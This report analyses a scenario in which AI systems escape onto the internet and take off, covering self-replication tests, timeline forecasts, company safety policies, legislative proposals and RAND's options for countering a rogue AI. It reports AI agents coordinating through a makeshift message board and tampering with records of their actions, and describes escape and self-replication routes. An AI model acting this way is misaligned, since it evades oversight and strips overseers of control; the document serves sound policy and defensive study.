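As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a self-sustaining population of rogue AIs of any size. On 18 November, IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reported a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that rogue agents could take over the internet in the future. In the variant, governments have already formed teams to hunt rogue AIs by then, and news reports have caused a brief public panic.

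Some rogue AIs could exist without anyone having reported them. METR concluded in a 2024 analysis, summarised by Longterm Wiki, that if AI agents had expert hacking skills, authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down their hidden groups of computers. Its researchers disagreed about whether barely capable rogue AIs were likely to get hold of more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100 GPUs.

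A population of 100,000 would probably need far more than that. If each copy used two H100s, like the largest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment, they would need 200,000 chips, which would rent for about $1.75 billion a year at a dollar an hour each. Smaller models would need fewer chips, but cloud companies, fraud victims or the owners of hijacked servers would still have many chances to notice something.

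Suppose people find and report one in every thousand rogue copies each month. A population of 100,000 would then produce about 100 reports a month, while a population of 100 would produce about one a year. Real reports would be less regular, because copies that hide in the same way might all stay hidden or all be exposed together. Still, the lack of reports makes a population of 100,000 very unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against a few dozen.

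The variant takes its timetable from AI 2027, so the events it predicts might still happen, but later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. If the same delay applied to the variant, the first rogue AIs would appear between December 2026 and March 2027, and their population would reach 100,000 between May and September 2027.

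But slow progress in AI can't be the whole explanation if AI became able to copy itself almost when the scenario predicted. The missing steps seem to come afterwards. People would have to launch such systems in earnest, and the copies would have to keep running, pay for chips or steal them, and replace the copies that defenders removed. In AISI's tests, models were weaker at keeping copies running than at obtaining resources.

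### The forecast of November 2026

The forecasts behind AI 2027 have changed several times. They moved later after publication, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes Kokotajlo as writing that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), was only slightly earlier.

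Less than three months later, they made a much bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

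Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they work out that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is five months ahead of AI 2027. In even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

This doesn't contradict their finding that progress was running at 75% of the scenario's pace. That figure covers many measurable quantities, while the new one covers only how much AI is speeding up its own development, which matters more for an intelligence explosion.

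Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's research benefit per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
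| Their full model, using only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because several of the methods rely on recent information from Anthropic. METR would also not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If it were 1.3, and AI caused 80% of the increase as METR guessed, AI would have contributed a speed-up of about 1.24, hardly more than the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues use as a possible figure for May. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

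Others have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who argued against Yudkowsky that progress would be gradual, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

The November forecast makes fast self-improvement inside a company more plausible, but provides no evidence that an AI could spread across the internet or keep improving there. A forecast that can change this much in three months is also a poor basis for any plan that depends on the takeoff coming in a particular year.

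### The cost and value of detail

Each detail added to a scenario can only lower the chance that all of it comes true. If a scenario makes ten claims and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten come true is 11%. With twenty such claims, it is about 1%. Yet details such as named models and monthly totals make a scenario easier to picture, so readers may find it more convincing as it becomes less likely. The variant has more of this problem because it adds its own claims to those it takes from AI 2027.

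In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's authors, says that vague statements are more likely to be true but that working through a specific story is valuable even if that story is unlikely. *AI 2027* compares the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan. Its authors say that describing the whole sequence made them notice questions and connections they had missed. They think the project would have lost much of its value if they had simply written that a superintelligent AI would find some way to win.

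In the rogue-AI variant, for example, a cloud company realises that a rogue AI is renting its computers. If it tells the authorities, they will probably confiscate the machines without compensation, so someone at the company keeps quiet and sells access to the AI instead. This shows that the person best placed to report a rogue AI could have a reason not to, which a general warning that rogue AIs might rent computers would not have revealed. Governments could fix this by promising to compensate companies that come forward.

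That lesson requires only one AI on a rented server and a provider that would lose money by reporting it. This is far more probable than the whole story, which includes 100,000 rogue AIs and the theft of Agent-2. The committee's vote in AI 2027 is useful for the same reason. Whatever the exact dates and votes, a company could find worrying evidence about its best model while a competitor was close behind.

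One detailed story can still make planners overlook other possibilities. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, instead presents five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test their plans against all of them. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* compares four very different earlier stories about rogue AI. Clippy's story ends in human extinction. In another, *AI and Leviathan*, weak AIs spread like an old-fashioned computer worm, and countries respond by dividing up the internet and taking control of computing.

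Precise dates also let people see where a scenario went wrong. In *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI*, Ånestrand planned to write scenarios, wait a few months, see what came true and improve the method. Comparing the variant's predictions for 2026 with events shows that an AI that can copy itself in a test may still be far from being able to sustain a large population of copies on the internet.

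## What companies and governments have prepared

Most published plans cover only one or two steps of the internet takeover scenario. AI companies' safety policies now concentrate on self-improvement and give less weight to self-replication than they did in 2023. Lawmakers are debating how to inspect the companies and stop a dangerous project. Plans for responding to an AI that is already running on other people's computers are much less developed.

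### Replication in company policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that links the company's precautions to what its models can do. Under the first version, from September 2023, a model that showed early signs of self-replication would need stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, even if it was no help to terrorists or other criminals.

The threshold was awkward to test. As an early warning, Anthropic used five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model reached the warning line if it passed at least half of them, and one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the policy, questions whether these tasks matched the replication threshold they were meant to warn of. In notes from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it replaced the original placeholder tasks without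 updating the policy, whose ambiguous wording might have required an update. It thought the new tasks were a better test.

Version 2.0, also from October 2024, turned the trigger into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on safeguards, but the safeguards would no longer apply automatically. Anthropic said this level of autonomy mattered mainly as a step towards more dangerous systems, which might greatly accelerate AI research or earn money to run copies of themselves that would be hard to shut down.

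Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite from February 2026, has no replication threshold. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would keep what had worked, improve what hadn't, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Those are reasons to rewrite the policy, but they don't explain why Anthropic removed the replication threshold. Anthropic made three smaller updates by the end of May 2026 and didn't mention replication in its notes on them.

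Self-improvement has become more prominent over the same period. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold in its new policy means doubling the overall rate of progress, or making two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year. In October METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to that threshold, but METR used a later period as its baseline and covered only well-specified tasks.

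OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed in a similar way. The original, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as a category of risk. A model that could survive and replicate profitably with minimal human instruction would have reached the highest level, and OpenAI promised not to develop such a model further until it had reduced the risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that in April 2025 OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate category and moved autonomous replication to a list of research categories. The updated *Preparedness Framework* describes the research categories as areas that could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking.

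The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a danger has to meet. It must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Replication is more measurable now than it was in early 2025, because AISI and Palisade have since published tests that track it from one model to the next. It is harder to say whether replication is severe on its own. A weak model that copies itself between badly defended servers is a nuisance, and the harm depends on what else the model can do.

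*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, objects that OpenAI shouldn't wait until it can describe a particular danger in detail, especially with systems that act and copy themselves autonomously. This is a good reason to keep testing replication, because copies make almost any other harm harder to reverse, but it makes a weaker case for the 2023 rule. By May 2026, a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone could download had copied itself between vulnerable machines. A company that required strict protection for every model with that ability would soon have to protect nearly everything it built this way, and the rule still wouldn't cover the open-weight models that people can already run themselves.

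Dropping the threshold still leaves some defences against an escape. Anthropic's 2024 security plans include requiring several people to approve access to model weights, monitoring that access, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. These measures help whether a foreign spy or the model itself tries to steal the weights. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also commits the company to developing internal safety procedures for incidents.

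### DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on AI progressing without large jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind the company's research, including "approximate continuity", which means that AI's general abilities won't leap ahead while compute and research effort rise only gradually.

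This assumption lets DeepMind work by trial and error. Researchers can try a safety method on today's models, see where it fails, and improve it before they need it for much more capable ones. Shah and colleagues accept that if AI went in one step from a chatbot to a system that could replace all human work, they would probably fail to anticipate some major problem.

DeepMind's plan assumes that AI abilities will rise in step with research effort, but not that they will rise gradually over time. If AI does more and more of the research, effort could multiply within months and abilities could rise just as quickly. The plan is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff, although a fast takeoff would leave much less time to fix flaws. Suppose each of five new generations of AI reveals a flaw that takes three months to fix. If the generations arrive a year apart, the company can fix each flaw before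 the next generation. If they arrive a month apart, it has to either pause or build the next generation with the flaw still there.

The assumption does fail in Steven Byrnes's scenario, where a new method goes from unimpressive to superintelligent with hardly any more compute. Researchers would then have learned little about the dangerous model from the earlier ones.

### The recommendations of September 2026

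The most detailed public proposals for handling an intelligence explosion are in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its more than 20 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

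The AI pioneers and executives who warn of an "intelligence explosion" mainly consider one inside a company, driven by better software. One danger they describe is escape over the internet, in which AI systems set up lasting networks outside their developers' control. They think an explosion is far from certain (Olson 2026, *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). But they argue that it would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures now and activate them if the evidence gets stronger.

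Their first group of recommendations would give governments more information about what happens inside AI companies. The companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their software is improving, how they supervise AI researchers, and what has gone wrong. Independent evaluators could also work inside the companies, much as inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules, including laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice, either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to measure.

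The second group of measures would help steer and slow an explosion. Governments could make continued development depend on safety measures, or limit how fast capabilities may rise, which GovAI's summary of the paper calls a speed limit. They could also arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research jobs, and prepare ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement to slow down. The third group would help society adapt, with emergency plans, better defences against biological attacks, and legal limits on what governments may do with very capable AI.

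Many of these measures would be worth having even if an explosion never came:

| Aim | Useful mainly in an intelligence explosion | Useful more widely |
|---|---|---|
| See inside companies | Estimating returns to research; watching for the start of an explosion | Incident reports; independent audits; evaluators inside companies |
| Steer and slow | Speed limits on capabilities; checks on agreements to slow down; plans to deter a rival from scaling up automated research; war games about an explosion | Safety requirements; isolated test networks; options to pause a dangerous job; funding for safety research; sharing incidents between countries |
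| Adapt | None, though all of them would be more urgent | Emergency plans; biological defences; limits on governments' use of AI; faster government decisions |

The measures in the middle column are conditional plans, which are useful only if a particular scenario happens. This category isn't exact. For example, estimates of the returns to research would also be useful if they showed that an explosion was unlikely, because governments could then focus on something else.

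Isolated networks would help most against the internet scenario. Chan and colleagues point to the July incident at Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. If the test machines had no physical connection to any outside network, agents couldn't get out that way, and a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and its testing partner would do less damage. But much AI research uses online tools and data, so isolation would make it slower and more expensive.

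A speed limit is the clearest example of a conditional plan, but it would be difficult to enforce with today's measurements. If the limit were twice a company's earlier pace, METR's main estimate would put Anthropic just under it, but other reasonable analyses of the same data would put Anthropic well under or well over. A regulator could therefore conclude either that the company had broken the limit or that it hadn't. The company would also have a strong reason to dispute the method, particularly if a rival was close behind.

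Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse these powers. For example, a badly designed rule might let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Requiring a regulator to publish its measurements and apply the same limit to everyone would reduce that risk, though the published measurements could help competitors.

### Bills and powers to stop

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI that overlap with these recommendations, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

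Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

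Requiring approval before release would do little by itself to stop an intelligence explosion, because a company could use an AI for research without ever releasing it. The SAFE AI Act would cover unreleased systems, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their forecast may well be wrong, but a bill designed for a fast takeoff should include at least some emergency powers that take effect immediately.

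Strong AI legislation might also take a long time to pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which makes such legislation much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). President Trump would still have to sign it.

Britain has similar gaps. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report to the House of Commons, lists ten, including the lack of legal powers to examine models, enforceable containment, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. That gap matters especially for self-replication, because a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

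Companies can stop voluntarily. Stan reports that by late September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face incident. A legal power to force a stop would matter most when the people in charge know of the danger and carry on, as the committee votes to do in *AI 2027*.

### If a rogue AI is already loose

*Infinite Potential*, an October 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise on how a government might respond after an AI escapes. Participants acted as senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and damaging economies and armed forces, and nobody knew why. The participants badly needed to know who or what was behind the attack, because that determined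 how to deal with other countries. They also wanted infrastructure that could survive such an attack and a response plan made beforehand.

A month later, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined the most drastic responses. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, assumed that the AI had already spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened a catastrophe. He considered only options that might work globally and that the United States could perhaps carry out alone at short notice:

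| Option | Likely effect on the AI | Cost and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics | Very uncertain; may disrupt power grids more than computers | Massive damage to power and communications; possible nuclear retaliation |
| Withdrawing the internet's main routes | Most traffic might stop, but a capable AI could find other routes | Severe harm to essential services; needs control of network companies in many countries |
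| Shutting down the central directory of internet names | Most name look-ups fail after about a day, but the AI could use numerical addresses | Severe harm to essential services; needs control of 12 organisations, three of them based abroad |
| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | Slows traffic without stopping it | Severe economic harm; thousands of people at hundreds of sites |
| Releasing programs that compete with the AI for computing power | Unknown; a strong AI might remove them | Could take over ordinary computers and be hard to remove |
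| Releasing an AI that hunts the rogue one | More promising, but speculative | The hunter might itself escape control |

Vermeer is sceptical of the nuclear option. One explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take around 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding can cut it to a tenth. Large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings, so the attack might leave much of the AI running while crippling the people trying to stop it. Other nuclear powers also could not easily tell the attack from the start of a war.

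An internet shutdown is less destructive. It would stop the AI from spreading to new machines and make it much harder for scattered copies to train together, but copies that were already running could continue on their own machines. People would then have to find and delete them without using the internet to coordinate, while many hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to operate.

The internet's central directory is probably the easiest part to shut down, since nine of the 12 organisations that run it are American. But local copies of its records would keep most of the internet working for about a day. An AI could make 100,000 copies of itself in that time at the idealised pace of Palisade's chain of copies. At the Toronto worm's pace, the shutdown would have plenty of time to take effect, but people would also have time to try a less harmful response.

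Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options. A hunting AI could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into. Training runs on scattered computers suggest that this would give the hunting AI a large advantage. But to keep up, it would have to spread and act with little supervision, and limits that kept it under control might also make it lose. Nobody could safely build and test such a system during a crisis.

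Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on plans agreed in advance. He left out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably work better wherever authorities could identify specific targets. If 80 copies of an AI were running on rented servers, a few cloud companies could shut down most of them. The most useful preparation may therefore be to decide who can order a data centre to switch off a customer, and to make sure someone answers the phone at weekends.

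In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes a later RAND strategy under which the United States would keep its options open, because nobody knows how the approach to superintelligence will go. The strategy includes "break-glass plans" for crises and better information about the most advanced AI at home and abroad.

### Talking to other governments

An escaped AI could attack computers in many countries before anyone knew where it came from. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When their presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account,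 the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The incident channel addresses the problem RAND's participants faced. If American agents broke into Chinese government systems by accident, a quick warning might persuade China that it wasn't under attack, and technical details could help it find the copies. A warning would also help after a much smaller incident, so the channel is worth having regardless of how fast takeoff is.

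Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek worldwide safeguards against losing control of AI, and says Britain would need support from the United States and China. Even if those two agreed, the incident channel would work in a crisis only if a government admitted that an AI from its own country had escaped, probably before it knew how bad the damage was.

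## How much planning the scenario deserves

Planning for an AI that takes off over the internet uses money, skilled people and political attention that could go to other dangers. Some people would give it priority because nobody could prepare once the takeoff had begun. Others would wait for clearer signs, or would instead fund measures that help in many kinds of emergency. How much planning is worthwhile depends on how likely the scenario is, how much a plan would help, what resources it would take, and whether it would do harm if the takeoff never happened.

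### The case for preparing early

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that technical safety research should assume a fast takeoff, because today's work would be only a tiny part of the total if takeoff were slow. A slow takeoff would make the danger obvious, and safety work might then attract as much support as climate change does. The extra work could be hundreds of times what people had done before. Researchers could also study AI close to the dangerous kind, which might make their work several times more valuable.

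Preparing for a fast takeoff can be more valuable than preparing for a slow one, even if the fast one is less likely, because it may receive much less work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast takeoff has a 10% chance and a slow one 90%, and that the slow one would receive a hundred times as much work. If every doubling of the total effort is equally useful, one more researcher adds a hundred times as much in the fast case. Weighting by probability gives 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the fast case and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the slow one, so the researcher would do more good by preparing for the fast takeoff. The advantage shrinks if little useful work is possible before anyone has seen the AI in question.

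Plans made today would also fit a sudden takeoff better than a gradual one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that capable but not yet superhuman AI could change the economy and society so much that present work on institutions and policy would be irrelevant by the time it was needed. A law written for today's companies and agencies is most useful if they still exist in much the same form.

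Some preparation can wait for more capable AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider whether people could leave most problems to a superintelligent AI that shared their aims. They think this makes sense for some work, such as drug discovery, which AI may soon do far faster than people. It doesn't make sense when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it, or when the chance to act disappears early. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it. They could therefore agree to share power now, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to agree.

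An escaped AI would probably arrive before anyone had a trustworthy AI strong enough to stop it. Some preparations are also slow, such as passing a law or negotiating a hotline with a rival government. Better software for cleaning infected machines can wait longer, since AI will probably help write it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the shortage of time by imagining the past century at ten times its real speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. A government that mishandles an ordinary computer worm can do better next time, but it might not get a second chance against an AI that had taken control.

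### The case for waiting

Hanson agrees that foom would justify early work, but he puts a much lower value on that work because he thinks foom is unlikely. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017), he observes that companies and countries are far more powerful than individuals, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control. He expects the same methods to work on AI unless one system becomes stronger than the rest of the world combined.

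In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and any resources they used now would not be available then.

*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, argues that the warning signs that would justify starting work on AI risk may already have appeared. It mentions Paul Christiano, who thought safety work was urgent even though he didn't consider foom highly likely. The reply is much stronger now than when Hanson wrote, because AI is measurably speeding up research at a leading company and models have broken into real organisations' systems, so researchers no longer have to guess what such AI will be like. But Hanson's point about cost still holds, because money spent planning for one rare case is gone if something else happens.

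Lawmakers face a similar choice. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to start with laws that make companies disclose more, and to add binding rules once the evidence supports them. He worries that detailed rules written too early would appear to improve safety without doing so. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* replies that going step by step looks naive if powerful AI is one or two years away, as Amodei estimates. One compromise is to pass the binding rules now but have them take effect only when the evidence meets a clear trigger.

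MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one such trigger, the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. Agreeing on it beforehand would help because each step on the way may look too small to justify an alarm. A trigger also saves money. Suppose a precaution costs one unit to prepare and 20 to carry out, and the trigger has a 5% chance of occurring. Preparing and then waiting costs two units on average, a tenth of the cost of carrying out the precaution immediately. If the trigger gave enough warning in only half of the real emergencies, waiting would still provide half the benefit. In Byrnes's scenario, where a small team makes a sudden jump, the trigger might give no warning.

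### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how to compare a plan for the internet scenario with a more general precaution.

Suppose the chance that an AI improves itself very fast is 0.5. If it does, the chance that it copies itself across the internet is 0.3. If it does both, the chance that it goes on improving there is 0.2, and if all that happens, the chance that it outruns detection and response is 0.5. The chance of the whole scenario is:

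0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5%

In a hypothetical example, an escape plan would reduce losses by 10%, but only in the full scenario. A general measure, such as better protection for important computer systems, would reduce losses by 3%, but in a range of emergencies with a combined chance of 30%. Each emergency would cause a loss of 100 units, and the general measure would cost ten times as much as the escape plan.

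| | Escape plan | General measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an emergency in which it helps | 1.5% | 30% |
| Reduction in losses if that happens | 10% | 3% |
| Average benefit, in units | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Cost, in units | 1 | 10 |
| Benefit per unit of cost | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The general measure does six times as much good in total, but the escape plan is so much cheaper that it does more good per unit spent. Someone with 11 units should buy both. Someone with ten should buy the escape plan first and spend the other nine on part of the general measure. So a cheap plan can be worth funding first even if it takes up less than a tenth of the budget.

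The ranking depends heavily on the assumed 20% chance that the AI keeps improving on captured machines. At 12%, the two measures would be equally good value, and below that the general measure would be better. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to tell 12% from 20%, and the evidence from scattered training runs suggests that it could be much lower, unless an AI far better than today's finds a way round the obstacles.

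Side effects matter even more, because the escape plan would also be in place in the 98.5% of cases where the scenario doesn't happen. If it did 0.2 units of harm in each of those, the average harm would be 0.197 units, more than the 0.15 units of benefit. A system for quickly disconnecting data centres, for example, would be a tempting target for hackers. A plan that goes unused until it is needed has a much better chance of doing more good than harm than one that changes how the internet works every day.

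The example also assumes that every emergency is equally bad. If the full scenario caused six times as much loss as the others, the escape plan would do as much good as the general measure, at a tenth of the cost. Many people who worry about the scenario think the loss would be much more than six times as large.

### Why the links tend to hold together

The 1.5% is correct for those numbers because each is the chance of a link holding if the earlier ones do. People can easily make the mistake of estimating each link separately and then multiplying, which treats the links as independent even though a single factor could make all four more likely.

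Here is another invented example. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI turns out to be extraordinarily capable, and each link then has an 80% chance. In the other 90% of cases, each link has only a 10% chance. Averaged over both, each link has a 17% chance. Someone who multiplied 17% by itself four times would get 0.08%. The right method is to work out the two cases separately:

0.1 × 0.8⁴ + 0.9 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.041, or 4.1%

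The true risk is about 50 times the careless estimate. Almost all of it comes from the case where AI is extraordinarily capable, so a plan that works only against a clumsy AI would barely reduce the risk. Such a plan might still be valuable against ordinary rogue AI, but it should then count as a general measure rather than as planning for this scenario.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note on which dates for advanced AI people should prepare for, describes a link between when powerful AI arrives and how fast it takes off. If each improvement in AI is hard, expensive or slow, powerful AI will arrive later and the takeoff will be slower. An early arrival would suggest that improvements are easy, which is a reason to expect a faster takeoff, so people should not estimate the date and the speed independently.

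Some links in the chain can also make later ones less likely. An AI that is improving quickly in a company's data centre has less reason to leave for slow, scattered machines. News of rapid self-improvement might also put security teams on alert, which would make an escape easier to detect. These effects make the full chain less likely, though they probably matter less than the AI's overall ability. For each link, planners should first try to picture a world where the earlier ones have already happened, then ask how likely the link would be in that world.

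### Small chances and enormous stakes

If the full scenario killed all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, a 1.5% chance of it would mean 120 million expected deaths. Ord similarly equates a 1% chance of human extinction with about 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World War caused. A plan that cut the 120 million by 10% would save 12 million lives on average and would be worth almost any realistic price.

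The size of the stakes justifies spending on both plans, but the choice between them depends on probability, effectiveness and cost. If the other emergencies were equally deadly, the general measure would save 72 million lives on average.

This calculation becomes misleading when the probability is tiny and the stakes have no obvious limit. Suppose someone claims a plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 quadrillion people who might otherwise never be born. That comes to 10 million lives on average, nearly as many as the escape plan would save. If the chance is one in a trillion, it comes to 10,000. No evidence could show which probability is right, so the person guessing can get whatever result they want. The plan might equally have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the disaster, which would cancel the benefit.

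In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard complains more broadly that the elaborate formulas in such calculations give an impression of rigour, although people can use them to justify almost any policy. He is right about the one-in-a-billion case. His complaint is weaker when someone compares two precautions against similar losses and shows which numbers would reverse the answer, because critics can then dispute those numbers.

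Planners can guard against the distortion by counting only people alive today and dividing the least certain probability by ten. The escape plan would then save about 1.2 million lives on average. It would no longer be better value than the general measure, but it could still easily be worth its cost. Funders shouldn't support a plan on the basis of a calculation that favors it only when trillions of future people are counted.

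### When the assumption is wrong

A plan made for one scenario may be useless if events take a different course. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. It contrasts this with two other paths, one where AI first transforms the economy and one where it first changes how people find information and make decisions. On the silent path, it makes sense to prepare for automated safety research and a coordinated slowdown. If the economy changes first, governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and different groups may be in power.

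Forethought thinks that people who prepare only for the arrival of superintelligence are implicitly betting on something close to the silent path. It considers two defences of that bet. The first is that AI will advance too quickly to change much else before superintelligence arrives. Forethought doubts this because technology seldom makes large jumps and today's AI already seems close to being able to transform many activities. The second is that people who work on the problem early would have unusual influence because few others would be helping. Forethought accepts that this is possible in theory but finds many of the proposed measures underwhelming, though it admits that this judgement is subjective.

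The problem is also less neglected than it was in 2014, when Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote and hardly anyone outside a small community was thinking about fast takeoffs. By 2026, leading AI scientists were publishing recommendations on intelligence explosions and members of Congress were drafting bills. One more person working on an intelligence explosion inside a company therefore adds less than before. Far fewer people are working out how to find and remove an AI that is already running on other people's machines, so neglect is a stronger reason to work on that.

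Planning for a fast takeoff can also make one more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned that drawing attention to the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage people to build it. They also gave the example of AI modelled closely on the brain, which might be hard to understand and control. That is a reason to avoid it if takeoff will be fast anyway. But such AI might also be too opaque to improve itself quickly, so someone who could still influence the speed of takeoff might prefer it. Planners who assume that takeoff will be fast would miss this option.

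The assumption of a fast takeoff is most dangerous when it is used to justify drastic action. A government convinced that a rival's AI would take over within days might attack its data centres, and a company might race to build its own AI first. If the assumption were false, the harm could be as irreversible as the harm the action was meant to prevent. An attack therefore requires much stronger evidence of a fast takeoff than drawing up an emergency contact list does.

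### Yudkowsky's warning about convenient assumptions

In 2022 Yudkowsky, by then very pessimistic about humanity's chances, criticised people who respond to bad odds by assuming that something unlikely is true. They reason that everyone is doomed otherwise, so they may as well plan for the case in which their idea works. Yudkowsky thought that people who do this stop living in the real world. They usually go on to assume away other unwelcome facts, and soon they are planning for a world that has almost no chance of existing. He wrote that if there were ever a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, people would get to make "exactly one of them, ever".

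Yudkowsky was warning about assumptions that make success look possible, so it is odd to apply this warning to foom, which is frightening. He also thought foom was likely, so he was following his own advice when he planned for it. But someone who gives foom a 2% chance and builds a whole strategy on it is making the mistake he described, even though the assumption is a gloomy one.

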